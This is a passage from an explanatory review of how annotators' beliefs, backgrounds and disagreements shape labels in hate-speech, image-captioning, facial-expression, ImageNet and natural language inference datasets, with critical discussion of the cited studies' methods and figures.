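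Differences between individual words were large. BERT's false-alarm ratio was 1.00 for posts with the word "bisexual" and 0.03 for "Buddhist". Some of the extreme ratios are based on very little data. "Non-binary" appears in only 13 test predictions, and each post was in the test set about 20 times over the 100 rounds, so all 13 probably concern one post. Counting repeated predictions for the same post as separate observations also makes the coefficients look more precise than they are.

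Even together, the three studies do not trace a stereotype from a person to a classifier, because the survey participants' labels were not used to train one and the assistants whose labels were used never reported their stereotypes. The false alarms could come from the assistants or from the way Gab's users write. If most posts that name a certain group are hateful, a classifier can learn to treat the name as a warning sign even if every label is right. To test the effect of stereotypes directly, researchers could have annotators with different stereotypes label the same posts, train the same classifier on each set of labels, and compare its mistakes.

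### How much identity explains

Knowing an annotator's age, gender or race mostly does not help to predict that person's labels, which suggests that background does not largely determine them. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) added such information to models that predict individual annotators' toxicity labels and found no significant improvement. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes its members.

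Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured the effect of annotators' socio-demographic traits on their labels in three datasets, which averaged between 9 and 81 annotations per item. No single trait explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation in labels for the same item, and in two of the datasets the maximum was below 3 per cent. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

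A small effect on individuals can still be visible in averages. Suppose 55 per cent of one group and 65 per cent of another, equally large group find a post offensive. Group membership then explains only about 1 per cent of the variation, and knowing a person's group doesn't change the best guess about their answer, which is "offensive" either way. But with 1,000 people from each group, chance would typically move the gap by only about two points, so a ten-point difference would be clear.

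When Wang and colleagues gave language models the annotators' traits, predictions of individual answers barely changed. Accuracy was 59 per cent with or without the traits when the models worked from prompts alone. But the error in predicting the share of people who would find an item offensive fell by about a third. Part of that gain may arise simply because a model without information about the annotators tends to predict the same answer for all of them, which pushes its predicted shares towards all or nothing.

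Studies also contradict one another about which annotator traits matter. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, list earlier papers that found effects of country, race, gender or age and others that found none. They reanalysed several datasets with a method that allows for some annotators being stricter than others. In one dataset, 262 people gave about 13,000 ratings, or about 50 each. If an analysis treats these ratings as independent, a few strict older annotators can look like strong evidence about older people in general. With their method, no trait had a clear effect of its own in that dataset or in a second dataset on hate speech, although an earlier analysis of the first had found some effects.

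Annotators' traits did matter in combination with the text. In the set of 13,000 ratings, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. The method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have missed weak ones. The patterns also varied considerably between datasets.

Political views seem to divide people more reliably than demographic traits do. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) analysed about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 American adults. When Sirotkina randomly split each image's raters in half, the gap between Democrats and Republicans in one half correlated at 0.74 with the gap in the other. The correlation was only 0.27 for age and 0.20 for gender, so most of those gaps were noise. Part of the difference arose because the age groups could be as small as seven to ten people per image. The study covered images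 rather than offensive language, but its results fit the finding that beliefs predicted ratings of anti-Black posts better than race did.

Many datasets can't show whether annotators' disagreements are related to their backgrounds or beliefs, because they record the disagreements but not who the annotators were. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) presents a benchmark for models that handle images and text, for which annotators judged 300 TikTok posts about a German state election. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.81 on whether a post was political and 0.48 on whether it was intolerant. The benchmark scores models against the spread of answers on intolerance but does not relate that spread to the annotators' backgrounds or beliefs.

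### Whose judgement should count

Some of these disagreements would disappear with more information. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes posts that lack context from posts on which several views are valid. Whether a reclaimed slur is hateful depends on who wrote it, so an annotator who knows who the writer is can give a better answer. The meaning of "I hate boomers" is clear, but people disagree about whether boomers can be targets of hate speech, and knowing more about the writer won't settle that.

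For the second kind of post, there is a good case for one platform-wide rule. A post has to stay up or come down, and two people who write the same words should get the same result. People can also challenge a published rule, as they can written guidelines for annotators. Judging posts separately by group would require someone to decide who belongs to each group and who speaks for it. Since traits explain so little of the variation, "the Black view" or "the women's view" of a post would hide a lot of disagreement within the group. A single rule can still include what a minority knows, for example that "-ass" is often just a suffix.

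One reason to keep annotators' judgements separate is that a majority vote can hide objections from the people a post attacks. If 13 per cent of annotators are Black, as in the study with 641 participants, and five random annotators read each post, about half of all posts will have no Black reader and fewer than 2 per cent will have a Black majority. When a post attacks Black people, the other annotators can therefore outvote Black readers almost every time the two groups disagree, and the final label will not show that anyone objected. Separate votes would at least let a platform see whom its majority rule fails and change the rule without paying for new labels.

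A dataset can keep the votes separate even if the platform applies one rule, so the two cases conflict less than they seem to. It is harder to decide how the rule should use the votes. Removing every post that any group finds offensive would protect people from attacks that the majority tolerates, but it would also remove harmless posts in African American English that outsiders misread. It makes more sense to give extra weight to the people attacked when a post is an attack, and to speakers of the dialect when the question is what the words mean.

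Choosing annotators by race alone may change the labels less than its supporters hope, because Black and white participants' average ratings of the anti-Black posts differed by only 0.26 points on a five-point scale. The labels would change more if annotators were chosen by belief. According to Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, the makers of some hate speech datasets have selected annotators for their liberal views. A platform that did the same would be deciding the disputed cases when it hired its annotators, and it would need to defend that choice as openly as it would defend a written rule.

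## How pictures of people are described and classified

Flickr30K is a dataset of more than 30,000 photographs with five captions each. One photograph shows a blond girl and a bald man with his arms crossed, standing indoors and looking at each other. One crowd worker wrote just that. Two others wrote that her boss was scolding or criticising her, a fourth that a manager was talking to an employee about job performance, and a fifth that "Sonic employees" were talking about work. Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, uses these captions to challenge the assumption that such descriptions contain only what the image shows. Annotators' beliefs about people can affect labels on photographs as well as on offensive text.

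### Guesses in captions

Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier (2013) published the instructions for Flickr8K, a subset of Flickr30K, in *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task*. A good description "should not make unfounded assumptions about what is occurring in the image", and the researchers rejected "The dog is angry because he is hungry" as speculation. They gave no example warning workers against guessing a person's job, family ties or origin. In separate instructions for people who scored the captions, they accepted some likely guesses. They listed "couple" as a good description of a man and a woman walking a dog (though it can just mean two people), and corrected "Dogs sadly playing in a fountain" because the dogs looked happy.

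Van Miltenburg looked through part of Flickr30K and sorted the unwarranted inferences into six kinds:

| Kind of inference | What the picture shows | What annotators added |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A man and a girl facing each other | He is giving her a stern lecture |
| Ethnicity | Dark-skinned people, not always in the United States | They are African-American |
| Event | People sitting in a gym | They are watching a game |
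| Goal | A man fastening a climbing harness | He wants to have some fun |
| Relation | Older people with children | They are the parents |
| Status or occupation | A man in a workshop | He is a graphic designer |

Some of these guesses may be right, but if nothing in the photograph shows that the man designs graphics, a model trained on the caption can only learn what kind of person annotators assume to be a graphic designer.

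Annotators also mentioned ethnicity unevenly. Van Miltenburg sorted the 697 pictures with "baby" in their captions and searched the captions for phrases such as "Asian baby":

| Babies | Pictures | Pictures with ethnicity mentioned | Share, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Asian | 66 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Black | 36 | 4 | 11.1 |

Every caption here could be accurate, since "Black baby" can be a correct description. The bias appears only when one compares groups, and it suggests that annotators treated white as the default. But the counts are very small, and the search would have missed other wordings. In some of the Asian pictures, the caption gave the mother's ethnicity, not the baby's.

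A qualitative study like this can prove that annotators guess and suggest what they guess about. It can't show how often they guess, because van Miltenburg paged through the images looking for interesting patterns instead of drawing a random sample. The six kinds are also one person's classification. Van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016) did measure agreement on their categories in a related study of negations in the same captions, *Pragmatic factors in image description*, and reported a kappa of 0.67.

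The captions also do not show why annotators guessed as they did. They may have taken the man for the boss because of his sex, his age or his crossed arms. Finding out would require a similar photograph with the roles reversed.

### Men's and women's smiles

Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, tried to make that kind of comparison for facial expressions. They used action units, a standard way of coding the movements of facial muscles. In this system, happiness combines raised cheeks and narrowed eyes (AU6) with lip corners pulled up (AU12). The labels are unbiased, by their definition, if men and women who make the same movements are equally likely to get the label "happy":

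P(happy | AU6, AU12, man) = P(happy | AU6, AU12, woman)

They detected the movements with OpenFace, a face-analysis program. On 24,600 photographs that experts had already coded, its accuracy was about 86 per cent for AU6 and 89 per cent for AU12, with no significant difference between the sexes. The table shows how often faces with both movements had the label "happy":

| Dataset | Source of the photographs | Men, per cent | Women, per cent |
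|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | Laboratory | 83.8 | 77.1 |
| Chicago Face Database | Laboratory | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| ExpW | Web | 80.1 | 87.0 |
| RAF-DB | Web | 80.8 | 90.5 |
| AffectNet, labelled by people | Web | 77.8 | 86.0 |
| AffectNet, labelled by a model | Web | 90.7 | 93.4 |

The differences were statistically significant in all the web datasets but neither laboratory dataset. The pattern was reversed for anger, with men more likely to get the label. Younger people were generally more likely than older people to be labelled "happy". Chen and Joo found no systematic difference by race, but most of the people in these datasets were young and white, so the checks on age and race were weaker.

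They conclude that any gap left after controlling for the movements must come from the annotators, because OpenFace is equally accurate for both sexes, but that doesn't follow. Their figures imply that OpenFace detected raised lip corners on about 30 per cent of the women in ExpW and 23 per cent of the men. Suppose these were the true shares of people smiling, and annotators labelled everyone correctly. If a program detects 90 per cent of real smiles and wrongly reports one on 10 per cent of other faces, 79 per cent of the women it picks out will be smiling, but only 73 per cent of the men. The labels for those faces would then differ by six points even though the annotators were unbiased. The replication of ImageNet had the same problem when it matched images by noisy vote counts.

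The laboratory datasets largely avoid this problem because men and women posed the same set of expressions. Chen and Joo suggest that the labels in these datasets agree better because experts vetted them, but the matching poses may also contribute. The gaps in the web datasets therefore probably overstate the annotators' bias. Some bias is still likely. Chen and Joo cite psychological research in which observers judged women's faces happier than men's even when the smiles were equally intense.

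To see what models learn from the labels, Chen and Joo trained a ResNet-50 on ExpW and tested it on laboratory photographs in which 36.3 per cent of both the men and the women were happy. The model classified 39.2 per cent of the women and 33.4 per cent of the men as happy, a gap of 5.7 points. Chen and Joo then relabelled some randomly chosen men as happy and some randomly chosen women as not happy, until both sexes had the same share of "happy" labels for each combination of facial movements. A model trained on the new labels had a gap of 0.5 points. But the new training set also had equal numbers of men and women for each combination, so better balance may explain part of the improvement.

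Switching labels at random equalises the averages but makes some individual labels wrong. Chen and Joo therefore prefer to leave the labels alone and add a penalty during training. For each photograph, they take another with the same movements and one with different movements, and compare how far apart the three are in the model's internal representation:

penalty = max(0, squared distance to same movements − squared distance to different movements + margin)

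The penalty trains the model to treat faces with the same movements alike, even if their sexes and labels differ. It reduced the average gap from 5.9 points to 0.6 for ResNet-50 and from 7.9 to 2.8 for a smaller network, although the results varied considerably across five runs.

Soft labels, which *Faces of Fairness* (2025) suggests for ambiguous expressions, would preserve annotators' disagreements but wouldn't remove a bias that most of them share. Automatic labels may carry such a bias too. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), an audit of a huge collection of web images, reports that men are over-represented among angry faces and women among happy ones. The audit relied on classifiers, so the pattern could come from the photographs, from the labels used to train the classifiers, or from both.

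### Snobs, debtors and associate professors

In *Excavating AI*, published in September 2019, Crawford and Paglen pointed out that some ImageNet categories for people, unlike a smile, can't be seen in a photograph. A photograph of a pregnant woman asleep on an aeroplane was labelled "snob", and one of a young woman on a beach towel was labelled "kleptomaniac". ImageNet even had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, though the two ranks don't look different. Crawford and Paglen compare this to physiognomy, the pseudoscience of reading character from people's features. To show what a model would learn from these labels, they trained one on the people categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where anyone could upload a photograph and see how the model labelled it.

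ImageNet's labels for people came from the same procedure as its object labels, in which annotators could only accept or reject the name used to search for a picture. The striking examples that Crawford and Paglen picked for their essay don't show how common the problem was. ImageNet's maintainers counted the cases in an audit they had begun a year before the essay appeared.

In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) had twelve graduate students sort the 2,832 people categories into offensive, sensitive and safe. Offensive categories included slurs, while sensitive ones, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", could offend if applied wrongly. The researchers told the students to err on the side of caution, so the number of unsafe categories is deliberately high. They also told them to ignore whether a picture could show the category.

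Crowd workers then rated how easily they could form a mental image of each safe category, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). "Hobbyist" averaged 1.20 and "rock star" 4.86. Yang and colleagues recommended using only categories that scored at least 4:

| Result of the audit | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
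| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |
| Total | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

A category can be easy to imagine without being visible in a photograph. "Daughter" got a perfect 5, perhaps because raters thought of their own daughters, but nothing in a photograph of a woman marks her as one. Raters also gave unfamiliar words low scores. "Cotter", a Scottish peasant, got 1.70, while "peasant" got 3.36. The 158 categories are therefore a rough selection. Yang and colleagues also doubt some of them, and ask whether "basketball player" should be replaced by a description of a person interacting with a basketball.

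The maintainers had disabled downloads of the full database in January 2019. In March 2021, ImageNet (2021) announced the removal of 2,702 people categories, 28 more than the table implies. The 1,000 competition classes stayed the same. Only three of them are categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

### Why relabelling cannot repair these categories

Anyone can look at a photograph and check whether the label "pier" should be corrected to "suspension bridge". Checking the label "debtor" requires the person's bank records, but new annotators have only the same photograph. If they disagree with the original annotators, neither group has better evidence, and if they agree, it may be because both groups share an idea of what debtors look like.

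Requiring more agreement among annotators can make a dataset less representative. Yang and colleagues found that the images for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Search engines favoured such pictures, and annotators agreed only on the most distinctive ones. Suppose 1,000 photographs show Bahamians, 50 of them in costume, and a strict vote accepts 40 of those 50 and 10 of the rest. Every accepted label is correct, but the share of people in costume has risen from 5 to 80 per cent, so a model trained on the accepted photographs would learn to recognise the costume.

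High accuracy doesn't prove that a category is visible either. Yang and colleagues trained a network to distinguish 143 of the safe categories. Its accuracy was 63.8 per cent on those that were easy to picture and 53.0 per cent on the others. But it reached 89 per cent on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the images showed old artefacts instead of people.

Such a category should be removed or replaced with something the picture does show. Crawford and Paglen doubt that this is enough. They argue that deleting offensive terms is no easy fix because someone still decides what images mean, and they object to assuming a fixed link between images and concepts, even for "corn". When the removals were announced, they told The Art Newspaper (2019) that they applauded the team for taking a first step. They are right that choosing categories always involves judgement,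 but some choices are less arbitrary than others. People can look at a photograph and check whether someone is playing a trumpet, but not whether that person is a snob.

### Appearance and self-report

Annotators can label some personal attributes consistently if the label describes how someone looks. For *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), four annotators labelled people in AI-generated pictures of five occupations. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.82 for perceived gender and 0.74 for perceived race or ethnicity. Generated pictures suit such labels particularly well because the people in them have no identity that an annotator could get wrong.

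A label for a real person's appearance can still differ from that person's identity. Yang and colleagues collected labels for perceived gender, skin colour and age on 13,900 images, and two workers were enough to reach consensus on 70.8 per cent of them. Workers could answer "unsure" about gender, and did so for 58.2 per cent of the images in the category "birth", which included newborn babies. The team used the labels to measure which groups were underrepresented in ImageNet (only 6.2 per cent of images, on average, showed people with dark skin). It decided against publishing the labels for individual images because a mistake could distress the person in the photograph. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) reflects the difference between appearance and identity in its labels, which describe people in Google's Open Images dataset by gender presentation, with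 terms such as "predominantly masculine".

Current tests of multimodal language models include both cautious and careless versions of these questions. *HumaniBench* (2025) tells models to use only visible traits and to answer "Uncertain" if their certainty is below 0.4. That threshold is low, since a well-calibrated model that is 45 per cent certain will be wrong more often than right. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) asked models to choose a person's occupation from a list that included "Criminal". One answer was "engineer" because the person was smiling, and another was "musician" because of dreadlocks and an open mouth. The models had to guess because the prompt required an occupation. Asking for reasons produced explanations but added no evidence. The test is useful for exposing stereotypes, but the answers would make poor labels.

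An annotator who has only a photograph must guess the person's ancestry, but a dataset's creators can ask the person instead. Sony AI did this for the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in November 2025. It contains images of nearly 2,000 paid participants from over 80 countries, according to ETCentric's *Sony Debuts Benchmark for Measuring Computer Vision Bias* (2025). Participants reported their own ancestry and could choose more than one region, according to the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025).

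A self-reported ancestry label can be true without being visible in a person's face, so it doesn't justify training a model to infer ancestry from faces. FHIBE is instead meant for evaluating fairness and robustness (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). A tester can use the participants' answers to check whether a face detector misses people from some regions more often than others, without needing the detector to predict anyone's ancestry. This approach is hard to extend to datasets as large as those collected from the web. Nature Asia reports that FHIBE's makers found it challenging and expensive to create, whereas ImageNet's makers had collected more than a million images for its people categories from the web, without asking the people in them.

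## Sentence pairs judged by many people

In natural language inference (NLI), annotators disagree even though they have everything the question refers to, which is two short texts. An annotator who guesses a stranger's ancestry from a photograph, by contrast, lacks facts that the stranger could supply. The NLI task is to assume that the first text, the premise, is true and decide what this means for the second, the hypothesis. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, explained the task to annotators using the example of a woman on a beach with her feet in the water. "The woman is outside" follows (entailment), "The woman is in her living room" conflicts with the premise (contradiction), and "The woman has brown hair" does neither (neutral).

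Other pairs are less clear. In one pair from MNLI, a widely used collection, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising inserts printed in advance) "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5". Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked four annotators for their answers and reasons. Two chose neutral because the premise gives a lowest price but no highest one. One chose contradiction, taking 5 or 6 cents to be the price. The fourth chose entailment, with the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", and seems to have misread cents as dollars.

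The task's definition leaves room for such differences. In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the premise is true. NLI researchers have mostly used a looser test, asking whether a typical reader with ordinary background knowledge would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Some linguists wanted stricter rules, but the makers of the large datasets preferred natural judgements from untrained people.

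### One cluster of ratings or two

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski wanted to know whether disagreement on such pairs is noise. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 people on Mechanical Turk, who moved a slider from definitely false (−50) to definitely true (50). After removing unreliable workers and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They rescaled each worker's ratings because some people use the ends of a slider more than others.

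If everyone is aiming at the same answer and missing it by varying amounts, the ratings should form one bell curve. If people read the pair in two ways, the ratings should form two clusters, and a mixture of bell curves will describe them better:

probability density at x = w₁ × first curve at x + w₂ × second curve at x + …

The weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) add up to 1 and give each cluster's share of the ratings. Suppose 60 per cent of the ratings lie around 1 on the rescaled slider and 40 per cent around −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single bell curve fitted to all the ratings peaks at 0.2, where almost nobody put the slider. A new rating of 1 or −1 is nearly three times as likely under the mixture as under the single curve.

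Adding curves always improves the fit to the ratings one already has, so the researchers held back ten ratings per pair and checked whether one curve or several predicted them better. For most pairs, one curve was enough. For 20 per cent, a second cluster had a weight above 0.2, and more than two substantial clusters were rare. The answer to one of the divided pairs depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful, and the answer to another depended on whether what someone confesses must be true.

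The held-back ratings show that these clusters would appear again with other raters, so random slips can't explain them, but a misreading that many people share could. Ratings that pile up at one end of the slider and tail off towards the middle can also produce a second curve, even when there is only one reading.

People disagreed more when they saw more context, even though missing context explains the disagreement over some offensive posts. To test the effect of context, the researchers changed one word in sentences from Wikipedia and showed people either the two words alone, the two sentences, or a whole paragraph with the changed sentence. The variance of the ratings rose with each step, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Tiredness from reading longer texts should scatter ratings at random, but the evidence for separate clusters was also stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for single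 words. In one example, people agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, many decided that it did not, while a smaller group still thought it might.

### A hundred labels for each pair

Most NLI datasets have far fewer labels per pair. MNLI and SNLI, a similar collection based on image captions, have five labels for each pair in their development sets (the items used to check models during development), and the majority label becomes the official answer. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) selected the 3,113 pairs on which only three of the five annotators had chosen the official answer, and collected 100 new labels for each. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, also covers 1,532 items from a related task, in which people choose which of two events better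 explains how a story got from its beginning to its ending.

The majority answer changed for 25 per cent of the SNLI pairs and 32 per cent of the MNLI pairs. These pairs had low agreement, and those that changed make up only 3.8 and 5.1 per cent of the full development sets, though relabelling the other pairs might have changed more answers. Many of the changes probably occurred because each pair originally had few votes. Suppose 55 per cent of people consider a pair neutral and 45 per cent an entailment. If five annotators split three to two between these answers, the majority will choose entailment 45 per cent of the time.

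Even with 100 labels per pair, the majority label can change when new people are asked. Nie and colleagues collected another 100 labels from new people for each pair in a random sample, and the majority label changed for 14 per cent of the MNLI pairs in the sample. In one SNLI pair, the premise is "a person is gliding with a huge parachute attached to them" and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty people chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. Nobody recorded their reasons, but both answers make sense. Parachutes normally bring people down safely, but nothing in the premise indicates that the person is in danger or even descending.

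The team tested workers on pairs with one clear answer, on which more than 95 per cent of 50 earlier annotators had agreed. It could not judge workers by how often they agreed on the other pairs, because it wanted to measure disagreement there. About 40 per cent of applicants for the NLI task failed an entry test of five clear pairs. The team also hid clear pairs among the real items and blocked workers who got too many of them wrong. The remaining workers answered about 92 per cent of the clear pairs correctly. Mistakes at that rate could account for all the votes for an answer that gets only five or eight out of 100, but they cannot produce an even split.

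Nie and colleagues then tested BERT, RoBERTa and other leading models of the time. These matched the majority label on about 90 per cent of the pairs with the most agreement, but only about 50 per cent of those with the least. Most of their apparent mistakes were therefore on pairs that divide people, such as the parachute pair, where "neutral" isn't clearly a mistake. The researchers question whether it is useful to keep improving scores on such pairs.

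They suggest also comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the three answers with the shares of people who chose them. Their measure is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when the two match exactly:

distance = √(½ KL(people, midpoint) + ½ KL(model, midpoint))

The midpoint is the average of the people's shares and the model's probabilities. KL(p, q) is the sum of p × log(p / q) over the three answers, and it is larger when p and q differ more.

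| Compared with the answers of 100 people | Distance on SNLI pairs | Distance on MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| RoBERTa, large version | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Another 100 people | 0.06 | 0.07 |

On the MNLI pairs, RoBERTa did no better than a model that considers every answer equally likely.

### What later models do

Newer language models have improved little at matching the majority on these pairs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 of the MNLI pairs to nine models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models disagreed with the majority on 28 to 36 per cent of the pairs. RoBERTa had disagreed on about 36 per cent of the full set, although it had the advantage of being trained on MNLI.

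The models also tend to miss the same pairs. All nine differed from the human majority on 51 pairs, while independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' mistakes, 0.39, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

A panel of nine models is therefore a poor substitute for a range of human readers. About half of the models' shared departures came from choosing contradiction too often, which suggests the models share a tendency.

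Letting a model reason before it answers changes its first choice more than how it divides probability among the alternatives. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. On the MNLI pairs, reasoning brought six models' probabilities closer to people's answers but made five models match the majority less often. They then gave each model the reasoning text the others had written. The text accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in accuracy but only 9 per cent of the variation in how closely the probabilities matched people's answers. Most of the variation in closeness depended on which model read the text.

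Models and people seem to find similar texts difficult. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers other kinds of text labelling, average agreement between 13 models and a human annotator fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones.

### Noise or human label variation

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that much disagreement between annotators is human label variation, in which several answers are plausible. The item may be ambiguous, the annotators may hold different views, or two labels may both be correct. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the answers cannot all be right. Interpreting disagreement as noise instead assumes a single correct answer, which more votes or a method such as Dawid-Skene should recover. Plank accepts a single answer for questions such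 as whether an image contains a bird, and lapses of attention are still errors.

Perspectivism is the view that datasets should preserve such variation. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, summarise two arguments for it. Aroyo and Welty treat disagreement as a signal and turn the votes on an item into a distribution. Cabitza and colleagues argue that several labels per item sample the range of perceptions, opinions and judgements in a population. There is also a practical reason to publish individual labels, since researchers can calculate the majority label from them but can't recover them from the majority label alone. Plank urges researchers to publish individual labels even if only for a small part of a dataset, along with annotator IDs and the time each annotation took.

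Kellert, Kondury and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, distinguish weak perspectivism, which keeps the individual labels, from strong perspectivism, which also uses the disagreement to train and test models. A series of competitions described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) encourages strong perspectivism. According to *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), entrants in the third edition had to predict both the spread of labels for an item and the label a particular annotator would give.

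Perspectivism can become an excuse for carelessness. If every answer counts as a perspective, no annotator can be wrong, and researchers have little reason to fix vague instructions. Gruber and colleagues point out a related circularity, in which researchers take varied labels as a sign that a task is subjective, then use its subjectivity to explain why the labels vary.

This objection is much stronger against strong perspectivism than against publishing the labels, because publishing them makes carelessness easier to find. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used individual ratings to identify and remove 14 workers whose ratings correlated unusually poorly with other people's. But the same filter could remove a careful person who consistently reads sentences in an uncommon way, and ratings alone cannot distinguish that person from a careless one.

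### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons

Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore collected reasons as well as labels. Their four annotators, master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, labelled 500 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI and wrote a sentence to explain each label. They could give a pair more than one label. At least a month later, they saw all 1,933 explanations without the writers' names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if everyone who wrote an explanation for it later rejected their own explanation.

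For the newspaper pair, all four annotators accepted both reasons for "neutral" and rejected the reason for "entailment". The annotator who had chosen "contradiction" withdrew that label, although two of the other three found the explanation for it reasonable. The study counts both "entailment" and "contradiction" as errors, but "contradiction" would have been kept as a valid label if the other three annotators had decided.

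Another explanation contains an obvious slip. For a pair about Jesuits in Asia, one annotator justified "entailment" by writing that "the speaker does not understand", which appears to be about a different pair. The annotator later rejected this answer but stood by a second label, "contradiction", which all the other annotators had also chosen.

| Labels kept | Distinct labels for the 500 pairs | Average per pair | Krippendorff's alpha |
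|---|---|---|---|
| All | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by the person who gave them | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by at least two of the other three | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

By the study's definition, 129 of the 878 labels, or 15 per cent, were errors. Deleting rejected labels tends to raise agreement, so the increase in alpha is not independent proof that the study removed the right labels. The more informative result is that pairs still had 1.5 labels on average after people withdrew their own mistakes.

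The second judgement is an imperfect test of error because annotators saw everyone's explanations. Some may have withdrawn a defensible answer because they found another argument persuasive. Others may have accepted a careless label because its explanation sounded reasonable.

The team also tested whether unpopular labels are likely to be errors. It ranked the 878 labels by suspicion in several ways and counted the errors among the 100 most suspicious. A random ranking would put about 15 errors in the top 100. Of the 100 labels with the fewest votes from ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers, 35 were errors, so their writers still defended most of these unpopular labels. Ranking by the four annotators' votes put 42 errors in the top 100, and ranking by their judgements of one another's explanations put 47 there. GPT-4, which also read the explanations, ranked 46 errors in its top 100.

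### Ambiguity, error and giving up

Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, studied a harder task, in which annotators decide how two neighbouring passages are related when no word such as "because" or "whereas" connects them. In one example, a man lowers a window and heavy rain is falling. One annotator thought he lowered it despite the rain, while another thought the passages only described two things happening at the same time.

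The researchers took 100 items that the same three crowd workers had labelled and sorted the 300 annotations:

| Result or likely cause of disagreement | Share, per cent |
|---|---|
| Agreed with at least one other worker | 35 |
| The text is ambiguous | 31 |
| Annotation error | 11 |
| The sentences are complex | 10 |
| The task design discouraged a suitable answer | 8 |
| A worker missed a subtle cue | 5 |

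Nearly half of the annotations that matched nobody else's came from ambiguity, and about one in six came from error. These shares depend on the researchers' judgement, because the researchers did not ask the workers for reasons and counted a label as an error if they could not justify it themselves. The design problem arose because workers chose relations by picking a connecting phrase, and some avoided the right relation because its phrase, such as "in that case", sounded unnatural in the passage.

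Yung and colleagues also trained a model to predict each worker's labels. It was right 84 per cent of the time with five broad classes, but only 44 per cent with 17 narrower ones. It learned that one worker favoured comparisons and another favoured causes and conditions. But it struggled with two workers who often chose "no relation", because they seemed to use this label when a passage was too difficult. Their label counts looked like a preference, but they were probably giving up. Such answers are hard to classify because giving up is neither an interpretation nor a slip.

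### A model of readings and slips

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement, like an answer in a survey, and try to separate what an annotator believes from how consistently the annotator expresses it. In their model, the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t depends on five terms:

label ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

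| Term | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| μ_j | The reading of the item that people generally share | The premise gives only the lowest price |
| δ_ij | This annotator's own lasting departure from that reading | "As low as 5 cents" means that the price is about 5 cents |
| β_j | Difficulty that affects everyone | The sentence is long and has two negatives |
| ρ_i | The annotator's habits across items | Often overlooks small words |
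| σ_ijt | Variation from one occasion to another | Tired today, or clicked the wrong answer |

The sum μ_j + δ_ij represents what the annotator considers the right answer, and the other terms affect how reliably the annotator gives it. The function f turns all five terms into a probability for each label. Unlike the Dawid-Skene model, this one has a term for personal readings.

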